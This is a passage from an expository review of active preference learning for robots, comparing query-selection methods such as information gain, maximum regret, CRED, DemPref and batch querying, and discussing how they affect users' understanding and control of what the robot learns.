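Information gain counts every bit of information about the weights equally, even if it doesn't change what the robot does. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) argue that this wastes questions, because different weights can lead to the same best trajectory. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and planned the best trajectory for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in behaviour fell into a few clusters, because many weight vectors produced nearly the same driving.

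The same thing can happen with the mug. If the arm can reach every combination of height and distance, a user with any of the first three weight vectors would be perfectly happy with the trajectory (1, 1), which is as low and as far away as possible. Only a user with weights (−0.6, 0.8) would prefer the high, distant trajectory (−1, 1). To choose the right behaviour, the robot only has to find out whether the user has those weights.

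Wilde and colleagues therefore choose questions by regret, the reward that a user loses when the robot acts on the wrong weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a set of weight vectors and plan the best trajectory for each.
2. Take two of these vectors, w_P and w_Q, with best trajectories P and Q. Calculate how much a user with weights w_Q would lose if the robot performed P, and how much a user with weights w_P would lose if it performed Q.
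3. Add the two losses and multiply by the probability of each vector under the current belief.
4. Repeat this for every pair of vectors and show the trajectories with the highest score.

As a formula:

score(P, Q) = b(w_P) × b(w_Q) × [loss(P, w_Q) + loss(Q, w_P)]

The paper measures each loss relative to the best reward the user could have had. A high score means two plausible users would each be very unhappy with the other's favourite trajectory. Whichever trajectory the user picks, the robot becomes less likely to make a serious mistake.

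If the planner uses (1, 1) for all three users who are happy with it, the only other candidate is (−1, 1). The robot therefore asks the height query, whereas with information gain it would ask the trade-off query. Maximum regret works better here. Before any question, the robot would perform (1, 1), with an expected reward of 0.90. One answer to the height query raises the expected reward of the movement it then performs to 1.00, while one answer to the trade-off query raises it only to 0.94. The robot learns more about the weights from the trade-off query, but much of that information concerns a choice the arm never has to make.

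Wilde and colleagues compared the two criteria with simulated users, repeating each experiment 200 times with 10 questions per run:

- In a driving task with four features, information gain found more accurate weights, but the resulting driving was equally good under both criteria.
- In a version with extra features, such as sideways acceleration, maximum regret brought about three quarters of runs close to the best possible driving by the eighth question. With information gain, the median run was still about 5% worse than the best after ten questions, and some runs were 20% worse.
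- In a navigation task with 19 features, most of them for areas that a user might want the robot to use or avoid, nearly all runs with maximum regret found the best route within five questions. With information gain, the average error was still about 15% after eight.

Maximum regret's questions were also at least as easy for simulated users to answer. In the four-feature driving task, these users picked the trajectory they preferred 94% of the time under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. The figures were 96% and 92% with the extra features, and 99% for both methods in the navigation task. The standard answer model generated these answers, so the percentages don't show that people would find the questions easier, and the paper calls for a user study.

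Maximum regret also has a drawback, because learning only what matters for the current scene may leave the robot unprepared for the next one. If someone stacks boxes on the far side of the table, the arm may no longer be able to carry the mug both low and far away. The first three users would then want different trajectories, and the robot would need the information about trade-offs that it had not collected.

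How serious this is depends on the features. Wilde and colleagues tested whether a robot's error in one scene predicted its error in others. In the four-feature driving task, the error in the robot's behaviour in one traffic situation predicted the error in five others much better (a correlation of 0.92) than the error in the weights did (0.28). In the navigation task, neither measure was a useful predictor. Two routes can pass through entirely different areas, so a robot that has learned the best route between two points may have learned very little about the rest of the building.

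### Changing the scene as well as the trajectories

A robot can prepare for new scenes by asking about them in advance. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot still selects pairs by information gain, but it can also redesign the surroundings in simulation. A delivery robot might ask which of two routes the user would prefer if one street were gravel instead of grass.

For a given scene, the robot samples weight vectors from its belief and keeps the ones that differ most from each other. It treats each as the user's true weights and plans the best trajectory for them, which the paper calls counterfactual reasoning. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and chooses the pair with the highest gain.

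An outer loop searches for the scene whose best pair is the most informative. Trying every scene would take too long, so the robot uses Bayesian optimisation. It builds a statistical model of how information gain depends on the scene, then tries scenes where the predicted gain is high or the prediction is still uncertain.

This approach should also avoid some of the mediocre options that information gain can produce, because every trajectory the robot shows is the best one for some plausible user. As the robot's belief about the user's preferences narrows, all the candidates for a given scene should get closer to what the actual user wants.

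Tung and colleagues tested CRED on Lunar Lander with varying wind, a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and a robot delivering food through a street network. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible features. With 10 simulated users, CRED reached a final correlation of 0.998 on Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the coffee task and 0.906 on the delivery task. Removing either the counterfactual reasoning or the scene design made learning slower or less accurate in every task.

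The researchers also recruited 25 people from a university campus to try the table and delivery tasks. They told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. Participants compared trajectories drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. They used the researchers' method and two alternatives in random order, answering six questions per task with each. One alternative chose the most informative pair from random trajectories in random scenes. The other showed trajectories based on the robot's current best guess, with some random variation. The table gives the medians.

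| Method | Reward correlation, table | Reward correlation, delivery | Mental workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Best guess with variation | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives, except that its lead over random trajectories in the table task was not significant. A correlation of 0.97 after six answers is impressive. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random scenes had been competitive with CRED, but real participants found them harder to judge and taught the robot less with them. Results from simulated users may therefore not hold for real people.

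However, the study measured how well people could convey a goal they had been given, not how well they could express their own preferences. The researchers also had to turn their instructions into exact weights. For the delivery task, they chose −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for route length. A participant who avoided asphalt but didn't mind grass would have followed the instructions reasonably well, yet their answers would have lowered the correlation.

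CRED also needs a simulator that can rearrange the scene, and it has to plan several trajectories for every scene it considers. Tung and colleagues list the computation this takes as a limitation. It also makes users wait while the robot works out what to ask next.

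## APReL and the methods that make querying practical

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) is a Python library that contains most of the methods described so far and lets a researcher replace one part without rewriting the others. To make teaching less tedious, it also lets the user start with a demonstration and the robot prepare several questions at once. Two further methods, one for nonlinear rewards and one for asking questions during a task, have separate code.

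### Interchangeable parts

| Part | What it does | What APReL supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and features | Simulates the robot and measures each trajectory | Works with any simulator that follows OpenAI Gym, a standard interface; the designer writes the features |
| Query type | Sets the form of the question | Pick the best of several, pick one of two or "About Equal", or rank them all |
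| User model | Gives the probability of each answer | The softmax model; the designer decides which of its parameters to fix and which to learn |
| Belief | Stores what the robot has learned | A set of sampled weight vectors |
| Selection criterion | Scores each possible query | Volume removal, information gain, regret, disagreement and Thompson sampling |
| Query optimiser | Finds the query with the highest score | A search through a fixed set of trajectories, for one query or a batch |

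The last two criteria in the table resemble maximum regret. With the disagreement criterion, the robot looks for two plausible but very different weight vectors and shows the best trajectory for each. With Thompson sampling, it draws weight vectors at random from its belief and shows the best trajectory for each, so the options tend to improve as it learns.

APReL chooses the trajectories it shows the user from a fixed set instead of planning new ones. This is much quicker, but the robot can't ask about movements outside that set.

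### Ten questions about a car in a valley

APReL's *Example* uses Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach a flag on a hill. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gather speed. The program works as follows:

1. The programmer defines three features: the car's minimum position (how far back it goes), its maximum position (how far forward it gets) and its average speed. Each is rescaled so that 0 is the average for random driving and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
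2. The program generates 10 random runs, which can form 45 different pairs.
3. It picks the pair with the highest information gain, plays the two runs as animations and waits for the user to enter 0 or 1.
4. It updates its belief, prints the new estimate of the weights and returns to step 3, until it has asked 10 questions.

Both runs in the first question fell short of the flag, and the user picked the one that got closer. The robot can still learn from two failures because it uses a linear reward. If going farther scores higher among short runs, it also scores higher all the way to the flag. After 10 answers, the estimated weights were −0.28 for minimum position, 0.73 for maximum position and 0.62 for speed. The programmers then trained a driving program on this reward, and the car reached the flag.

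The user sees the animations. A user sitting at the programmer's screen also sees two results printed after each answer, the information gain of the question and the average weights under the belief. The weights are hard to interpret without knowing how the programmer rescaled the features. The program doesn't show how certain the estimate is, why it chose this pair or how the car would now drive. Software outside APReL produced the final driving, so the most the library could have shown during the questioning was the best of its 10 random runs.

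The learned weights reflect more than the user intended. The user was trying to get the car as far forward as possible. Someone who cared only about that would have weights (0, 1, 0), but the learned weights have an alignment of just 0.73 with those. The robot gave weight to all three features because they go together in this task: a car that gets farther has usually reversed farther and driven faster. The mistake did no harm here, but the trained car also reversed as far as it could, which would be a problem if something fragile were behind it.

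It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the library. *APReL*, last revised in January 2022, describes several additions as still in progress, including Gaussian-process rewards and a criterion that lets the robot reveal what it has learned while it asks. APReL's *Overview* mentions Gaussian processes only as something users could add themselves. The documentation has no version number or date, and two of its commands don't work as printed, because the example uses a variable before creating it and the test command in *Installation* contains a stray word. The library also depends on OpenAI Gym, which Gymnasium succeeded in 2022. Anyone using APReL today will probably need to make some repairs.

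### Starting from a demonstration

A robot that considers all weights equally likely will waste its first few questions on preferences that hardly anyone has, such as wanting the mug to brush against the person. Palan and colleagues observed that a robot using comparisons is slow to find the right region of weights but can refine its estimate quickly once it has. Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to find the region, then comparisons, which are more accurate, to refine the weights within it.

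The robot gives each weight vector a starting probability that depends on how much reward the demonstration would earn under it:

starting b(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·φ(demonstration))

Here β_D measures how well the robot expects people to demonstrate. Suppose someone carries the mug fairly low and at a moderate distance, with features (0.8, 0.6) on the original scale from 0 to 1. If β_D is 5, the probabilities of the four users go from 25% each to 28% for (1, 0), 62% for (0.6, 0.8), 10% for (0, 1) and less than 1% for (−0.6, 0.8). Before asking any questions, the robot has almost ruled out the user who wants the mug high up.

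Bıyık and colleagues (2020) set β_D to 0.02 and the equivalent value for comparisons to 1, which keeps a clumsy demonstration from outweighing the answers that follow. They also proved that a robot using information gain learns at least as much if it gets the demonstration first as it would if the demonstration came later. The timing doesn't change the value of the demonstration itself, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it.

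More demonstrations don't always help. In simulation, three worked better than one for Lunar Lander and for the early stages of learning to drive, but worse for the Fetch arm. The researchers blame the quality of the arm demonstrations, which are harder to produce. Several poor demonstrations can make the robot confident about the wrong weights, so it needs extra answers to correct them.

In the original version of DemPref, the demonstration is also a third option that the user ranks alongside two new trajectories. If they like one of the new ones best, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so the user always has at least one reasonable option.

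#### The user study

In the study described earlier, 15 people taught a Fetch arm to reach past a block to a goal, and they preferred DemPref to demonstrations alone. Six of them had worked with robots before. The researchers then trained the arm in simulation on each learned reward and had the real arm perform three movements for each reward, in a different scene from the one used for teaching.

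The arm that learned only from demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often didn't reach for the goal. Its reward often put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the two test scenes. The arm would have lost more reward by passing the block than it would have gained by reaching the goal, so it stayed where it was. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that better features and more varied training scenes would probably have fixed this, so the study may understate how well demonstrations can work.

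Several participants complained about waits of about 45 seconds, which add up to about 11 minutes over 15 questions. One participant also had trouble with the questions: "It was tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]". They wanted the robot to explain the difference between the options, for example by saying which trajectory was better at avoiding a collision.

Bıyık and colleagues took this as a sign that volume removal, the criterion used in the study, produces questions that are too hard. Their 2020 version of DemPref instead uses information gain, which produced questions that people found easier to answer in the separate study described above. Easier questions only partly address the complaint, because a participant can see a clear difference between two movements and still not know which aspect of them the robot is asking about.

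The study also had no group that used comparisons without a demonstration, so the evidence that adding one helps comes only from simulated users.

### Asking several questions at once

The user waits before each question mainly because the robot has to draw a new set of weight vectors from its updated belief and then search for the best pair of trajectories. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured average waits of 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. When the robot prepared 10 questions at a time, it did this work only once per batch, and the average fell to between 4 and 6 seconds per question.

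In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) extended this work and replaced volume removal with information gain. They measured about 3 to 4 seconds per question with batches, compared with 36 to 146 seconds without. With batches, the user waits about half a minute and then answers 10 questions in a row.

Some of this saving comes from generating trajectories in advance rather than from batching. The slower method designed new trajectories for every question, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pregenerated pairs. A robot could also search such a list one question at a time. This would avoid some of the delay, but the robot would still have to update its belief and score the whole list after every answer.

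#### Keeping a batch varied

The 10 highest-scoring questions are usually near-copies of each other, so the robot has to balance how informative they are against how much they differ. Finding the best possible batch would take far too long, because there are about 22 million billion ways to choose 10 questions from 200. The researchers therefore keep the 200 best questions and try several shortcuts:

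- **Greedy selection** takes the top 10 and accepts the repetition.
- **Medoid selection** groups similar questions into 10 clusters and takes the most central question from each.
- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same with only the questions at the outer edge of the set, which tend to be farther apart.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar questions, removes the less informative one and repeats this until 10 are left.
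- **A determinantal point process** gives every possible batch a probability that rises with both information and variety.

The last method starts by measuring the similarity of two questions, i and j, from their differences in features:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical questions and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ controls how quickly it falls. The robot then builds a table L with the entries L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j, where q is each question's information gain. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to it. For a batch of two, this is:

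q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S₁₂²)

If the two questions are identical, S₁₂ is 1 and the batch has zero probability, however informative each question is. For larger batches, the determinant is the squared volume of a shape with one edge per question. More informative questions have longer edges, and similar questions have edges that point in similar directions, which makes the shape flatter.

In the mug example, the trade-off query, with ψ = (2, −2), has an information gain of 0.36 bits. A near-copy with ψ = (2, −1.9), in which the high trajectory passes slightly closer to the person, has 0.35 bits, and the height query has 0.20. Greedy selection would therefore pair the trade-off query with its near-copy. But if σ is 1, the determinant is about 0.00016 for that pair and 0.0051 for the trade-off and height queries, so the more varied batch is about 30 times as probable.

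Finding the most probable batch exactly is also too slow, so the robot builds one step by step, each time adding the question that increases the determinant most. Biyik and colleagues tested this method with 100 simulated users who never made mistakes. In four of five tasks, the robot learned significantly faster with it than with any other batch method. Successive elimination did best in the fifth task, Lunar Lander, and greedy selection was the worst overall.

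#### What the robot loses by not waiting

The robot chooses the whole batch before it gets any answers, so later questions may be about something it would already have worked out. Suppose it asks the trade-off and height queries together, and the user picks the low trajectory in the trade-off query. The robot now has good reason to think the user wants the mug low, so the information it can expect from the height query falls from 0.20 bits to 0.09. Asking the trade-off query again would provide 0.29 bits under the answer model, which assumes that the user answers afresh each time. Choosing varied questions is a sensible substitute for hearing the answers, but the robot still can't predict which questions those answers will make redundant.

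In the 2018 paper, Bıyık and Sadigh proved a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination, but it allows a robot with batches of 10 to ask 10 times as many questions. This is because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch contributes anything. The guarantee also shares the flaw in volume removal, because it applies to volume before rescaling.

The loss in practice is much smaller. In an abstract test system, a robot that chose questions one at a time learned more per question than one that chose them in batches. In Lunar Lander and the throwing task, the robot that chose one at a time did worse, probably because its search for new trajectories got stuck on poor ones. In the 2024 paper, batches were clearly ahead over the first four minutes of learning when progress was measured by time instead of by number of questions.

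There is less evidence from people. Ten people each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about throwing, in batches of 10. The car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, and the throws looked reasonable after about 100. Two participants had unusual preferences about collisions. One would rather hit another car than leave the road, and the other accepted some collisions as near misses if the car kept its speed. The robot was less certain about these two people's weights. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would rather answer batches or wait for better questions. It also used successive elimination with volume removal, and the 2024 paper recommends neither.

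Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because the robot learns most from the first few answers. CMA-ES-IG, the method by Dennler and colleagues that shows users better options, is a faster alternative.

### Preferences for something in the middle

Under a linear reward, more of a feature is either always better or always worse. If a user wants the mug at a medium height, no weight on height can express this. The designer could add a feature for the distance from the ideal height, but would have to know that height in advance.

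Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, drop the weights and learn the reward as a flexible function of the features. Their belief is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs usually have similar outputs. The similarity of two trajectories depends on the distance between their features:

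similarity = exp(−θ × distance²)

A larger θ lets the reward change more sharply between trajectories. The paper also fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero by subtracting a correction, because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

When the user picks A over B, the robot raises its estimate of the reward for A and similar trajectories, and lowers it for B and trajectories like B. If a user prefers medium height to both extremes, the estimated reward therefore peaks at medium height. The estimates remain uncertain for trajectories unlike any the robot has shown. The exact belief after an answer is hard to compute, so the robot approximates it with a new Gaussian process centred on the most probable reward function.

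The answer model also changes slightly:

P(A) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose S-shaped curve is almost the same as the standard model's, and σ measures how noisy the user's answers are. The robot still chooses questions by information gain.

#### The mini-golf study

Ten people taught a Fetch arm to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. With these two features, a linear reward is always highest at an extreme, such as hitting as hard and as far to the left as possible, so it can never make a target in the middle the best one.

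Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, in mixed order, plus five random questions as a test. The robot then took the best shot according to each method, and the participant rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
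| Linear reward, questions chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). The difference in prediction is small, since 12 percentage points is only six of the 50 answers given by 10 people to five test questions each. The ratings are more convincing, and they provide evidence that the studies of linear rewards lacked. With the same reward model and the same number of answers, real people liked the result better when the questions were carefully chosen than when they were random.

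The task was designed to make a linear reward fail, so the 3.4 doesn't show how well linear rewards work in general. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the true reward was a curve, the Gaussian process did better.

The added flexibility makes computation slow when there are many features, and the designer still has to choose them. There are also no weights to print, so even a programmer can't sum up what the robot has learned in a few numbers. The same researchers published a longer version in 2023, whose title adds "and Optimization", meaning the search for the best trajectory.

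### Asking in the middle of a task

In all of these methods, the robot learns first and acts afterwards. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) lets the robot ask questions while it works. The user compares two actions the robot could take next, such as slowing down or changing lanes, instead of two complete trajectories. Earlier methods for learning during a task mostly relied on people to take over and demonstrate, or to score the robot continually.

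The robot first practises many versions of the task, each with a different reward function. For each version, it learns Q-values, which are the total reward it can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. When it meets a real user, it only has to work out which version the user has in mind, without retraining.

At each moment, the robot estimates how much better its next action would be if it asked first:

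value of asking = expected Q-value of the best action after the answer − expected Q-value of the best action now

It averages the first term over the two possible answers. (This follows the paper's description in words, because the printed formula picks the best action separately for each possible user before averaging, which would give every question a value of zero.) The robot calculates this value for every pair of actions, or for a random selection if there are too many, and asks the best question only if its value is above a threshold the designer sets.

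Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be bold or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to a bold passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to a bold passenger and 8 to a cautious one. Without asking, the car should slow down, which is worth 6 on average. If the passenger always answered correctly, asking would raise the average to 9, so the question is worth 3. On an empty road where either kind of passenger would want to drive on, the question is worth nothing, so the car doesn't ask, even though it's still unclear which kind of passenger it has.

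#### The driving study

Twenty-two people tried this method and two alternatives on a simulated highway. In one alternative, the robot asked a question whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action, and in the other it asked at random moments. Participants first stated their preferred speed and lane, then answered questions over five drives with each method. They rated each method from 1 to 7.

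| | Value of asking | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important moments | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Offered reasonable options | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Asked intelligent questions | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Adapted to my preferences | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question twice in a row | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

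The new method was significantly better than random questions on all five ratings, but significantly better than the uncertainty method only on asking at important moments. That advantage is modest, given that most of the uncertainty method's questions were repeats, and a version without the repeats might have done as well. The new method did follow people's preferred speeds more closely. Among those who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was off by about 8%, compared with 15% for the uncertainty method and 11% for random questions.

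Myers and colleagues also ran the method on a real Fetch arm, which asked questions to learn where to push a cup. A program answered the questions, so the test shows that the method works on a physical robot but not that people can answer such questions about an arm. Two small movements of a seven-jointed arm are much harder to compare than "slower" and "change lanes", and the researchers suggest showing the user a simulation of each.

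The method also assumes that the user answers instantly, which is unrealistic in traffic. Myers and colleagues propose predicting useful questions several steps ahead, to give people more time to answer. The robot can also only recognise preferences like the ones it practised with. If it practised with preferences about lanes, speeds and following distances, a passenger who wants to stay away from lorries cannot communicate this through any action they choose.

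## What control over the learned behaviour requires

A passenger who can't tell a car to stay away from lorries may still know exactly how the car drives, and may be free to stop teaching it at any time. User control, meaning the ability to bring about the behaviour they want through their answers, depends on four separate abilities:

1. knowing what the robot has learned
2. foreseeing what an answer will change
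3. being able to express the change they want
4. deciding what the robot asks and when it stops learning

### One ability without another

A programmer who runs APReL's Mountain Car example sees the estimated weights after every answer, but can't tell from those weights how the next answer will change them. Even a user who can predict that an answer will make the robot carry the mug both lower and closer may have no way to ask it only to carry the mug lower. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions*, explaining what the robot was unsure about significantly improved participants' ratings of understanding, but not their ratings of expression.

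People can also communicate what they want to a robot without being able to predict its behaviour. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), ten people corrected a robot arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. The arm either learned from the pushes or gave way and then returned to its original path. Participants thought the learning arm understood much better how they wanted the task done (5.1 against 1.7 out of 7), but they found its responses no easier to anticipate (4.7 against 4.9). One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

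Being free to stop answering questions is of little use to users who can't tell what the robot has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), participants could end the questions whenever they liked, but some kept answering long after the robot was ready. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a household robot asked its own questions, so users didn't have to decide what to teach, but they could be left unsure whether it needed more teaching.

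In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used a cooking game to compare the effects of seeing a computer partner's settings and being able to change them. The settings determined whether the partner favoured or avoided jobs such as delivering dishes. The 116 participants played with hidden settings, with settings they could see but not change, and with settings they could adjust. They rated the partner on a 21-step scale after each round. When participants could see the settings, the partner seemed about 1.8 steps more predictable than when the settings were hidden, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Being able to adjust the settings did not make the partner seem any more predictable, but made it seem about 0.9 steps more effective and 0.8 steps more enjoyable at the same score. People therefore value control for more than the information that comes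 with it, at least in a game.

These ratings measure perceived control, which is how responsive the robot feels to users. Actual control depends on how the robot ends up behaving, and researchers can measure it by regret if they know the user's true weights. Users feel in control of a robot that reacts visibly to every answer, even if it learns the wrong weights and so gives them little actual control, and they feel less in control of one that keeps showing them poor pairs, even if it learns the right weights.

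### The side effects of an answer

The mug example shows how hard it is to foresee how an answer will change the weights. The features run from −1 to 1. The height query compares the lowest trajectory with the highest at the same distance from the person, while the trade-off query compares a low, close trajectory with a high, distant one. If the user picks the low trajectory in the trade-off query simply because it is lower, the average weights move from (0.25, 0.65) to about (0.75, 0.33), which roughly halves the weight on distance from the person.

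This happens because the robot receives the choice but not the reason for it. Under the answer model, the probability of the choice depends on w·ψ, which here is 2w₁ − 2w₂. Users are likely to pick the low trajectory if height matters more to them than distance, so the answer counts against distance as much as it counts for carrying the mug low.

The same choice in the height query moves the average weights to about (0.51, 0.55). Distance loses weight again, although the two trajectories didn't differ in it. Here w·ψ is just 2w₁, so the answer provides direct evidence only about height. The weight on distance falls because all four weight vectors in the belief have length 1, so a vector with more weight on height has less left for distance. The answer shifts probability away from (0, 1), which puts all its weight on distance, and toward (1, 0), which puts none there.

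Removing the limit on length would not solve this, because only the ratio between the weights affects which trajectory scores highest. But the effect depends on the robot's initial assumptions about the user. If the robot had started by treating it as equally likely that the user liked or disliked distance, positive and negative weights on distance would have cancelled out, and their average would have stayed at zero.

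When the table is empty, the user wouldn't notice either change, because the arm can carry the mug both as low and as far away as possible, and this trajectory scores highest before and after both answers. Suppose someone then stacks boxes on the table, so that the arm can produce only trajectories whose features lie within a circle of radius 1. The table below shows what the robot would do, and how much reward this gives a user with weights (0.6, 0.8), for whom the best possible reward is 1.

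| Answer | Average weights (height, distance) | Features of the robot's trajectory | Reward for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0.25, 0.65) | (0.36, 0.93) | 0.96 |
| Low, in the height query | (0.51, 0.55) | (0.68, 0.73) | 0.99 |
| Low, in the trade-off query | (0.75, 0.33) | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.87 |
| High, in the trade-off query | (−0.03, 0.83) | (−0.04, 1.00) | 0.77 |

The side effect of the height query helps this user, because the robot had been giving distance too much weight relative to height. But both answers to the trade-off query make the robot's behaviour worse for them. They want the mug lower without giving up much distance, and neither answer lets them say so. The trade-off query is still good on average, raising the expected reward over all four users from 0.70 to 0.83, and later questions should correct the robot's behaviour for this user. But a user who watched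 the robot straight after answering would have good reason to think it had misunderstood.

When two movements differ in only one feature, the user can more easily predict the effect of their answer, but the robot may learn less from it, as it does from the height query.

Physical corrections have similar side effects. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single correction changes many features. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a robot to carry coffee closer to the table but also tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. When the robot adjusted the weights of every feature a push had changed, the person had to correct it in an average of 5.24 time steps, partly to undo what it had learned by mistake. When it adjusted only the weight of the feature that had changed most, the average fell to 3.56.

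This rule isn't always better. In a study with 12 people, it produced more accurate weights when both the angle and the height of the cup needed correcting, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height more accurately by adjusting all the weights. The rule would also be harder to justify for comparisons, because the robot chooses the pair, and the feature that differs most between the two trajectories may not be the one the user had in mind.

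### When the robot lacks the feature

Suppose the high, distant trajectory in the trade-off query passes over a laptop. The user picks the low, close one to protect the laptop, but the robot has no feature for laptops, so it makes the same update as before and halves the weight on distance from the person. If the user answers a second pair like this the same way, the average weights reach about (0.91, 0.15). The robot is now more confident that the user doesn't mind the mug close by, and it still can't avoid the laptop. If someone moves the laptop to the near side of the table, the learned preference may take the mug right over it.

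*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested this problem by recording people's corrections to a robot arm and varying which features the robot had. When people corrected something for which the robot had no feature, their corrections also changed the values of the features it did have, enough to cause "significant unintended learning". The proposed remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its known features explain each correction and to learn less from corrections they explain badly.

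It is harder for a robot to detect that it lacks a relevant feature from comparisons than from physical pushes. A push can go in a direction that no known feature would explain, but a choice between two trajectories nearly always fits some plausible weights on the known features. The robot would notice a problem only if the user's answers began to contradict each other. That won't happen if the trajectories that avoid the laptop are always the ones closer to the person, because a preference for being close to the person would explain every answer.

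### Does efficient questioning weaken control?

Habibian and colleagues argue that informative questions can mislead the person who answers them. Their concern can be extended into an argument that efficient questioning weakens user control:

1. Informative pairs don't display what the robot knows.
2. Users judge what the robot knows by what it shows them.
3. To steer the robot, users need an accurate picture of what it knows.

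If all three premises are true, a robot that learns faster may be harder to steer.

#### Do informative pairs hide what the robot knows?

Habibian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It might show the user one trajectory in which it stays low and stacks the dishes, and another in which it stays high and doesn't stack them. A user who saw this pair would think the robot was still unsure about stacking.

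Habibian and colleagues model a person who takes the average features of the options as the robot's current plan, and the spread between the options as its uncertainty. In the earlier mug example, a robot that chooses options by information gain and is almost certain of the weights (0.6, 0.8) shows trajectories at (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0, 0), and the spread is 0.8 for height and 0.6 for distance. The person would infer that the robot plans to carry the mug at medium height and medium distance and is very uncertain about both, when it would actually carry the mug at (0.6, 0.8) and has very little uncertainty.

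So efficient questions are often misleading when the robot chooses them by information gain, the most common method, and can choose freely among trajectories. This is much less true of maximum regret and CRED, because each trajectory they show is the best one for some plausible user. Habibian and colleagues also found that a robot could reveal more of what it had learned without learning noticeably more slowly.

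#### Do users judge the robot by its questions?

Dennler and colleagues provide the best evidence that a robot's questions affect how much people think it is adapting to them. Fourteen people ranked trajectories, three at a time, to teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the robot's adaptation to them 4.5 when it chose questions by information gain and 5.2 when it used CMA-ES-IG, which shows better options as it learns (p = 0.009). They also ranked information gain last of three methods overall. Participants could press a "View Predicted Best" button at any time to see what the robot had learned, but having this option wasn't enough to cancel the impression left by the questions, perhaps because they seldom used it.

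The participants may also have been right that the robot adapted less. The researchers didn't know anyone's true preferences, so they couldn't measure this. In the study's simulations with four features, information gain learned the weights slightly better than CMA-ES-IG, but real people's preferences may not fit a linear reward.

#### Does steering need an accurate picture?

The weakest premise is that the user needs to know what the robot has learned. A user who answers each question honestly doesn't need to know this, because the robot chooses the next question. If the robot's features cover everything the user cares about and the user's preferences are stable, honest answers will eventually lead to the right behaviour, even if the user thinks the robot is learning badly. In the first in-person study by Habibian and colleagues, ten people saw no significant difference in how well the final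 behaviour matched their wishes, whether the robot had chosen questions only to gain information or also to reveal what it had learned. However, a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

Other parts of control do require users to know accurately what the robot has learned. They need this knowledge to decide when to stop and to notice when the robot has attributed their answers to the wrong feature. They also need it if they choose the pairs themselves. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies this last case. A teacher who knows the right answer can pick a pair for which the robot gave that answer a low probability, and so rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but only if they know which possibilities remain.

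In simulations with 10 to 30 features, teachers who always knew the robot's belief needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach an alignment of 0.8. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, their knowledge of the robot's belief became outdated and they needed about 1.1 rounds. They therefore lost a good part of their advantage but still taught faster than the robot could learn by asking.

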